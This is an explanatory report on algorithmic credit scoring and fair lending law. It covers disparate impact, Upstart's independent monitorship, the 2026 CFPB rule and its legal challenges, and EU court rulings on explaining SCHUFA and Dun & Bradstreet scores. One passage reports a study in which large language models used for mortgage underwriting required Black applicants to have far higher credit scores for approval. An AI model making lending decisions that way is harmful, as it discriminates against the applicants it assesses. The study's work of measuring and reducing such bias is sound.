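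As a simplified example of how default risk affects interest rates, suppose a lender wants to get back an average of $1,050 for every $1,000 it lends for a year, and borrowers who default repay nothing. In a group of applicants where 4% default, the other 96% have to pay about 9.4% interest. In a group where 10% default, the rate rises to about 16.7%. A lender that never charges more than 15% would refuse applicants in the second group.

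Lenders are not allowed to use race as an input, but income, savings and length of credit history differ on average between Black and white Americans, partly because of past discrimination in jobs, housing and lending. A model that uses these factors will tend to give Black applicants higher risk scores, much as the care-management score produced a racial gap without data on race. Upstart made a similar point about its own results in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, describing the gaps as an industry-wide problem with roots in "decades of racial inequities".

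### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The two most important federal laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home loans. Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to protect women and married people, and two years later extended it to cover discrimination by race, religion, national origin and age.

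Both ban disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. A lender cannot avoid the ban by replacing race with a close proxy, a variable that predicts default only or mainly because it reveals an applicant's race. Disparate impact requires no such variable and no intention. A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that the model causes a disproportionate harm to a protected group.
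2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need.

In modern lending, the alternative is usually another version of the model. Developers can drop variables, combine them differently or change the training settings, and many of the resulting models predict default about equally well but approve different people. The table compares two invented models, each tested on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants.

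| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 (60%) | 560 (56%) |
| Black applicants approved | 420 (42%) | 460 (46%) |
| Black approval rate divided by white rate | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 51 of 1,020 | 56 of 1,020 |

The ratio in the third row is the adverse impact ratio. Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and some lenders use a stricter threshold of 0.90. The alternative meets the 0.80 threshold but not the 0.90 one. It also causes five more defaults. If each default costs the lender $5,000, the extra cost is $25,000, or about $25 per loan.

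The ratio can understate the disparity when a lender approves most applicants. If a lender approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92, which passes both tests, even though the lender refuses Black applicants five times as often.

The law never set a number for deciding whether $25 a loan is too much. Under the CFPB's old guidance, the only test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a practice with less impact. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition would work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. In practice, the lender's own staff decide first, and a regulator or court reviews their choice only if somebody challenges it.

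### Upstart's education data

Upstart's lending model considers where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that this could penalise graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. It compared the offers Upstart made to invented applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings. A comparison of a few invented applicants also cannot show how the model treats real applicants on average.

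Before outside testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. Because that could also penalise minority-serving colleges, Upstart adjusted those colleges' income figures. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college that is not minority-serving and whose graduates earn $55,000.

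The adjustment helps only colleges that meet Upstart's definition of minority-serving, which requires at least 80% of students to belong to the same racial group. Federal law counts a college as Hispanic-serving when a quarter of its undergraduates are Hispanic, so many of the colleges in the original complaint would not qualify under Upstart's definition.

In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, agreed that Relman Colfax would test Upstart's lending model as an independent monitor. Upstart gave the monitor data that lenders rarely share, but the monitor could only make recommendations.

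### What the monitor found

The monitor first looked for close proxies and found no sign that any single variable stood in for race, national origin, sex or age. The test could not rule out proxies altogether, because a machine learning model can combine several harmless variables into something that reveals race, and the monitor had no way to check those combinations.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compared approval rates and reported an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, although the public version leaves out the exact figure. Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates in the most recent data, but their ratios were above 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern.

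Relman Colfax did not adjust these differences for income, credit history or anything else that affects the risk of default, so the gap does not show that Upstart treated Black applicants differently from white applicants with the same finances. The monitor left out these adjustments because even a legitimate variable might have a less discriminatory replacement. A low ratio therefore triggered a search for alternatives but did not count as a violation in itself. The monitor added that, in its experience with other credit models, a gap of this kind for at least one group was not unusual.

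The search produced many models, and the monitor focused on two. It measured accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, in which a higher number is worse.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

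Both models raised the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The profit estimates depend on Upstart's existing model being right about every applicant's risk. The monitor doubted this, because the model appeared to overpredict default and nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If some of them would have, the true loss of profit would be smaller.

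Lending to more people can hurt them if they cannot repay. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its extra error seems to come mainly from predicting early repayment. That error matters to investors, who lose interest income when loans are repaid early, but it does not mean that borrowers would be given loans they cannot afford. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who later defaulted, which was another argument against it.

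### How much accuracy is too much to lose

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its own model before the analysis was complete. The two sides therefore argued instead about what rule Upstart should apply to future models, and they never agreed on one.

Their disagreement is partly statistical. To test a model, developers divide past loans into several parts, or folds, train the model on all but one and measure its error on the one left out. They repeat this until they have tested the model on every fold. Suppose a lender's model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five folds, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each.

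Upstart compares the two models fold by fold. The alternative is 5 points worse every time, so Upstart would reject it as clearly less accurate. The monitor instead asks how much the existing model's average would vary on new data. In this example the average is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so a result between 493 and 507 would be unsurprising. The alternative's average of 505 is inside that range. The monitor reasoned that a lender willing to use a model that might score 505 can hardly say that 505 fails to meet its needs.

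Upstart is right that its comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. The monitor's range is also a problem because it shrinks as the lender does more testing, and a lender should not have to accept a less accurate model just because it tested its current one less thoroughly. With five folds, the range for Upstart's real model was 10 points either side of the average. With fifteen, it would have been about 5, and Model 2 would only just have qualified.

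But a difference in accuracy between two models may not matter to the business. The monitor trained a pair of models on older loans and tested them on loans from early 2019. The fairer model had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but was only 0.4 points worse on the new ones. This result calls for some caution because the monitor had used later data to choose the fairer model's variables. Still, other lenders routinely tolerate small losses in performance. Some do not rebuild a model until its performance has fallen by 5%, and they accept the same drop when considering a fairer alternative.

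Upstart replied that it differed from other lenders because it depends on banks and investors who could take their money elsewhere if its predictions got worse. This is a real business need, but the argument would be more convincing with evidence that investors notice a difference of 5 points. The monitor's main objection to Upstart's rule was that developers optimize the existing model for the chosen measure, so an alternative will nearly always do slightly worse on it. If any loss rules out an alternative, a lender can search for years without ever having to adopt one.

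By the time the monitorship ended in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly every other recommendation. It now tests for gaps before each update and searches for alternatives when the ratio is below 0.90, although it planned to use its newest search method only below 0.80. Upstart said its own approach could narrow the gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The company prevailed on how much accuracy to give up. The public reports do not include the number of Black applicants who would have received loans under the monitor's rule.

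### Apple Card and Earnest

Regulators reached different results in two other cases, partly because they made different comparisons. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, denied considering sex. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit histories generally got similar outcomes, and spouses who share their money can still have different debts and credit records. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its poor explanations.

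New York compared applicants with similar finances, whereas Upstart's monitor compared all applicants. New York's method is better at detecting a lender that treats women worse than equally creditworthy men. But it can miss a model that relies on a variable with a large effect on women when another would have worked as well, because it treats that variable as a legitimate difference between applicants. Upstart's gap might have looked much smaller under New York's method.

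Massachusetts took the opposite approach in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest over allegations that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and gave inaccurate reasons for some refusals. Earnest agreed to test its models and report to the state. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether a less discriminatory model existed.

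A lender that uses college default rates holds an applicant responsible for how other people from the same college repaid their loans, even when the applicant's own record is good. Upstart's use of education data raises the same problem.

### Do newer models narrow the gaps?

Machine learning can help people left out by older credit scores and still widen the gap between groups. If approval rates rise from 60% to 70% for white applicants and from 42% to 46% for Black applicants, both groups are better off, but the ratio of Black to white approval rates falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

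*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on American mortgages to predict default with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning, then simulated the interest rates lenders would charge. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and differences in interest rates grew both between and within groups. The researchers attributed most of the change to the model's flexibility in finding complex patterns of risk, and less of it to the model's ability to infer who was Black or Hispanic. A ban on proxies for race and ethnicity would therefore not have prevented most of the change.

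A study of another large online lender is more encouraging about access to credit. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael compared the lender's decisions with those a traditional model would have made on the same applications. The traditional model would have made rejection 60% more likely. The lender's model mainly helped people with low credit scores and short credit histories who were unlikely to default. The study looked at access in general, so it does not show what happened to racial gaps.

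Automation does not reliably remove unequal pricing. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages on which the lender bears little risk of default, so it is hard to justify a higher rate by the borrower's risk. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid, in total, over $450 million a year more than comparable borrowers. Online lenders had smaller pricing gaps than other lenders on one type of government-backed mortgage and similar gaps on the second type.

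Better data may matter more than a better algorithm. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were less precise for historically disadvantaged groups, mainly because their credit files contained less information. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Changing the model alone would not achieve this, because the files would still lack the information.

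Large language models raise the older problem of direct discrimination. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They varied the stated race and credit score on 1,000 real mortgage applications and asked the models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In the main experiment, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the model to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

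The experiment stated each applicant's race, which a lender could not lawfully use in its decision. Names, addresses and employment histories might give a language model similar clues, but the experiment does not show how strongly a model would react to them. The models tested are also now old. The result gives lenders a reason to test any language model before using it, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gap in a current model.

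### The rule of April 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever the law allowed. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the agency received came from individuals, and most comments opposed the change.

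The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action. The main employment discrimination law bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act bans those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The agency concludes that Congress was addressing lenders' reasons, not the results.

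Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has not always required a law to mention effects. In 2015 it allowed disparate impact claims under a second part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property loans and similar transactions, even though that part does not mention effects and is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB answers that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless the law covered unintended effects, and that ECOA has no equivalent exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a short passage of the Court's opinion, and a judge could find the similarity between the two laws more important.

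The opponents have the better historical evidence. When Congress extended ECOA to race in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited the Supreme Court's leading case on disparate impact. Regulators adopted that view the following year, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The CFPB accepts that the committee reports support disparate impact but says they cannot override the law's text.

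Opponents also point out that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider whether the violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can also violate the act by forgetting to send a refusal notice, so the provision would make sense even if discrimination always had to be intentional.

The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB fears that lenders worried about disparate impact will take race into account when designing policies, or avoid new methods that could expand credit. Critics told the agency that it had given no examples of this, and argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, particularly when an automated model makes the decision. In Upstart's monitorship, the monitor used race to choose among models, as the CFPB fears, but the alternatives it found would have led to more loans overall.

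The new rule also narrows what counts as a proxy. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination under ECOA only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Upstart's monitor had asked whether a variable's predictive power came mainly from its link with race, whatever the developer intended. Training can produce a model that relies on such a variable even if nobody chose it for that purpose, and the rule seems to leave that case outside ECOA.

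The CFPB had earlier taken a different view, requiring Upstart to research less discriminatory models under a 2020 letter that gave the company some protection from enforcement. Other agencies have since moved in the same direction as the new rule. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

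### The lawsuits

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to strike the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. One of the four is BLDS, a consulting firm whose statisticians worked on the Upstart monitorship. The four argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and did not follow required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) adds that they challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director, a claim that could defeat the rule without a decision about disparate impact.

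Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the Upstart monitorship. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the plaintiffs also object to two other changes. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Such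 programmes were another way to narrow lending gaps without changing the main model.

### What a refused applicant can claim

The answer now depends on the type of loan and the state where the applicant lives.

| What the lender did | Personal loan or credit card | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Considered race, or deliberately used a proxy for it | ECOA | ECOA and the Fair Housing Act |
| Used a neutral model with unequal effects | State law, where it covers disparate impact | The Fair Housing Act, and state law where it covers disparate impact |
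| Gave no reasons for a refusal, or inaccurate ones | ECOA | ECOA |

Mortgage applicants can still bring federal disparate impact claims because the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015, and the CFPB cannot change that by rewriting its own rule. The Court also held that an applicant must identify the policy that caused a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists. This is difficult when the policy is a confidential model.

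Someone refused a personal loan by Upstart has to rely on state law. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under its Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending, and Massachusetts has acted against Earnest over its lending model. Because of such state laws, national lenders may keep testing their models for disparate impact. Several told the CFPB that they would still need to, and one commenter expected little change in how banks organise this work.

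An applicant could still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, and opponents of the rule note that one federal appeals court has held that ECOA allows these claims. But the act protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. An applicant refused credit while the rule is in force might therefore win the legal argument but get no compensation.

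The duty to explain a refusal has not changed. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or did not score highly enough. Official guidance suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

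For a complex model, the lender first has to work out the reasons for its decision. One method is to change each fact in the application to a typical value and measure how much the score improves. Suppose an applicant scores 600 and needs 640. With typical credit card balances the score would be 630, with a typical length of credit history 615, and with a typical income 605. The notice would list the high balances first. The method is less reliable when the effect of one fact depends on another, because it changes only one at a time.

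A good notice can help someone correct an error or improve their chances next time. The lender does not have to explain how the model weighed each fact, though European law gives applicants stronger rights on this point. Applicants also cannot detect a disparate impact from these notices. A model could approve Black applicants at 70% of the white rate even if every refused applicant received an accurate list of reasons, and the gap would appear only when someone compared thousands of decisions. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so anyone making the comparison has to estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses.

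## Credit scores in the European Union: what explanation a refused applicant is owed

A refused applicant in the European Union (EU) can sometimes demand an account of how a company arrived at their credit score, which is more than the main reasons that American lenders must give. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Two women tested it in court, one after a bank refused her a loan and the other after a phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The EU's highest court agreed with both that a company could not withhold such an account from them. It did not settle what a good explanation of a complicated model looks like, and researchers disagree about that.

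### The agency or the bank

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, holds records on 67.9 million people and answers about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Its score is the estimated probability that a person will meet their payment obligations, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

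In July 2018 a woman known in court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which means that about 14 in 100 such borrowers will fail to pay, and rated her a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused her, although SCHUFA had no record of her ever missing a payment. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its methods in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

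That argument mattered because of Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA had these duties to OQ only if it had made a decision.

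The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain the score would fall on the bank, which generally could not explain it, rather than on the agency, which knew how it worked.

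The ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks use scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score could therefore count as a decision when one lender relies on it but not when another barely looks at it, even though the agency calculated it the same way for both.

The ruling also limits when agencies may produce scores at all. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a score that lenders draw on strongly is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. SCHUFA's main hope of an exception was a German law on scoring, but the referring court had serious doubts about it because the law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. Germany has since written a fuller legal basis, section 37a of its data protection act, which applies from November 2026 according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv. Austria's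 data protection authority found in 2025 that an automated score from the agency KSV1870 had breached Article 22 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### Who has to prove that the score mattered

German courts then disagreed about what an applicant had to prove, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. A court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's scores decide the outcome unless SCHUFA showed otherwise, and awarded one claimant €3,000. Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg noted that lenders must also consider income and other facts, and wanted specific evidence that the score had determined the individual refusal. The bank holds that evidence, and an applicant can hardly get at it.

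Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, largely sided with applicants on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that a claimant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. SCHUFA cannot do so by pointing to a bank's legal duty to make its own credit check, because that duty does not show how much weight the score had in practice.

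The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank might receive a mediocre score but refuse the loan because the applicant earns too little. SCHUFA would then need the bank's help to prove that income was the reason. That burden seems fair, since SCHUFA has a business relationship with the bank and the applicant has only a refusal letter.

SCHUFA formally won this appeal. The court set aside the orders against it and sent four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. The lower court had not checked whether the scores had affected the claimants. One of the scores may never have gone to any company, in which case SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

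### The €10 phone contract

The Austrian case was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, so she could not tell why she had been refused.

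An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company from this duty. Sending a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either one. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different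 data would have changed the outcome. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the good result it reported to CK and the bad one that led to the refusal.

The expert had a point, though, because a specialist can use a formula to recalculate the score and catch a mistake, even if the formula is useless to most applicants. A plain summary is harder to check. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that what the agency had told CK was contrary to the facts.

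If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the CJEU requires it to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the applicant may see. A country cannot decide the outcome in advance, so the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

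Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same approach to SCHUFA in October 2026. One claimant had received a table in which his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from the same bank, with no explanation. The table graded types of data from "++" to "–". The court considered this inadequate and said SCHUFA would have to explain how it set the grades and weighed the types of data against each other, and why the scores varied so much.

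But the court found that the GDPR gives applicants no right to learn how scientifically reliable a score is, so an applicant like OQ can find out why she scored 86% but not whether 86% of people with that score repay.

### What OQ and CK gained

On 19 November 2025, seven years and four months after the bank refused OQ a loan, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA's answers to her had been inadequate. The court ordered the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which had sided with SCHUFA in 2020, to act against the company. The authority may choose how, according to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026). SCHUFA does not have to reveal its algorithm, but PPC Land reports that it must rank the factors by their influence on OQ's score, explain how changes to her data would have altered the score, and say whether it used data about her neighbourhood. The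 court gave permission to appeal.

In October 2019 an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to give CK meaningful information, and that ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more. Her second lawsuit led to the CJEU judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and the Vienna court still had to work out what the company must tell her.

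Both women's cases helped later applicants more than the women themselves. Few people will go to court for years over a contract worth €120 a year, but the German claimants of 2026 could rely on both judgments. Many people probably have something to contest. *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), a study by the institut für finanzdienstleistungen, reports that banks and online retailers themselves estimated that about 6% of credit refusals were unjustified. An explanation helps those applicants most if it arrives while they still want the loan.

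### One refusal, three explanations

The Wiesbaden court wants SCHUFA to rank the factors behind a score, but for some models there is no single correct ranking.

Marta, an invented applicant, applies to a lender that approves anyone with a score of 630 or more. A typical applicant scores 700 and Marta scores 560. Unlike a typical applicant, she has an unpaid phone bill, a short credit history and several recent loan applications. The unpaid bill lowers her score by 60 points. Neither a short history nor several recent applications would lower it alone, but together they lower it by 80 points, because past borrowers with both often defaulted.

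The lender could tell Marta only that it considered payment record, length of credit history and recent applications, but that would be true of every applicant. Including the data held on her would be more useful, because she could then see that the bill in her record was her brother's.

Attribution methods go further and assign each fact a share of the result. One, already described for American refusal notices, changes one fact at a time to its typical value. Another uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. It starts from the typical applicant, adds Marta's unusual facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages the points each fact takes off. The bill always takes off 60. The short history takes off 80 if the recent applications have already been added and nothing if they have not. Each case occurs in half of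 the orders, so the short history averages 40, as do the applications.

| Fact about Marta | Points regained by changing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid phone bill | 60 | 60 |
| Short credit history | 80 | 40 |
| Several recent applications | 80 | 40 |

The bill is the least important factor by one method and the most important by the other, though both calculations are correct. The left-hand column shows how Marta's score would change if one fact were different, and its figures add up to 220 although she is only 140 points below the typical score. The Shapley values add up to 140, but only because the method divides between two facts a loss that neither would have caused alone.

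In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found the same problem with real data, including German credit records and the COMPAS scores. The six popular attribution methods they compared often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. A company that can choose its method can therefore choose, within limits, which reasons to give. It could lead with an unpaid bill, which sounds reasonable, instead of a postcode.

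A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the outcome, instead of ranking factors. Marta's lender could tell her that with fewer recent applications she would have scored 640 and got the loan. This is close to what the CJEU suggested, and it is the most practical advice of the three, because she can wait a few months and try again. If she had followed the Shapley ranking, she would have paid the phone bill first, which would have raised her score to 620, and she would still have been refused.

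But a counterfactual can leave out a lot. A longer credit history would also have got Marta the loan, and the lender decides which change to mention. If it mentions only the applications, she won't find out about her brother's bill. A good explanation would include both the data, so that applicants can correct mistakes, and a counterfactual, so that they can do better next time. A ranking adds less, and the lender should at least name the method that produced it.

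The Federal Court of Justice faced a version of this problem when it reviewed the Dresden court's order that SCHUFA disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly". It found that wording too vague. Its concern was with how courts phrase orders rather than with Shapley values, but a company told to name Marta's strongest factor would not know which column to use.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

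Some would say the problem is the model, and that a lender should use one simple enough for people to understand directly. In such a model, Marta's short history and her applications might each lower her score by 40 points, whatever else was true of her. Both methods would then give 60, 40 and 40, and there would be nothing to dispute once everyone agreed on what a typical applicant looks like.

SCHUFA has now built a score of this kind, which it launched in March 2026. The score adds up points for twelve criteria, and consumers can calculate it themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). It is meant to replace six scores for different industries that drew on more than 250 criteria (Blasek 2025). People who shop around also lose less under the new score, because several credit enquiries within 28 days count as one, according to PwC Legal. Some of Marta's applications might therefore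 no longer count against her.

When SCHUFA reported on its progress, about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new score, including eight of its 100 largest score customers, according to its *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. SCHUFA expected about 50% to be using it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their regulator's approval before switching. Many refused applicants will therefore still have been assessed with an old score.

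Where companies do use the new score, it largely solves the problem of explaining scores, but not of explaining refusals. TeamBank combined SCHUFA's figure with its own information about income and debts. An applicant who can recalculate her SCHUFA score exactly may still not know how the bank used it.

A simpler score may also be less accurate. TeamBank had its own version of the old score because its borrowers were riskier than those of ordinary banks, and a single score for every industry cannot be tailored in this way. A published table of points also does not show that the points are fair. Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA says it does not use age, origin, sex or name as criteria. But points for a long credit history would still favour older people over younger ones, and people who have always lived in Germany over those who have just arrived. Publication at least lets outsiders look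 for such effects, which they could not easily do with 250 secret criteria.

### The AI Act and its postponement

The protections described so far depend on an applicant complaining after a refusal. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to protect people earlier. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs, design it for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Lenders will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

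The Act does not set a figure for appropriate accuracy, so it will not end arguments like the one Upstart had with its monitor. Article 86 of the Act does give applicants another right to an explanation, this time from the lender. It covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only automated ones. Article 86 could fill the gap that SCHUFA's new score leaves, but it may not apply to the score itself, because a simple table of points may not count as AI under the Act.

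These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the day of the Wiesbaden judgment, the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal affected AI used to assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scores, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

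Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply with rules before anyone had worked out what they required in practice. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the wish to have technical standards and guidelines ready first, and businesses had worried about facing the August deadline without them. This argument is serious where the law requires something as open-ended as appropriate accuracy, because a small lender that guessed wrong could spend a lot of money on the wrong tests.

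Digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) opposed the delay as a retreat from protections the EU had only just agreed. It is also hard to argue that credit agencies were unprepared, since they have measured how well their scores predict default for decades. For some applicants, the effect of the delay may last longer than sixteen months. The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was in service before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A scoring model introduced in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one a lender could keep using it unchanged without ever complying.

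The regulation that delayed the AI Act's duties on credit scoring did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. Its full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists only the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery as the laws it amends. A separate proposal from the same package would loosen Article 22 by allowing a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the EU's legislators would negotiate over the data protection changes for at least two to three years. On that estimate, Article 22 will not change before the end of 2027, about when the postponed duties on credit scoring begin.

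## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: whether a fair model can be built and who may refuse it

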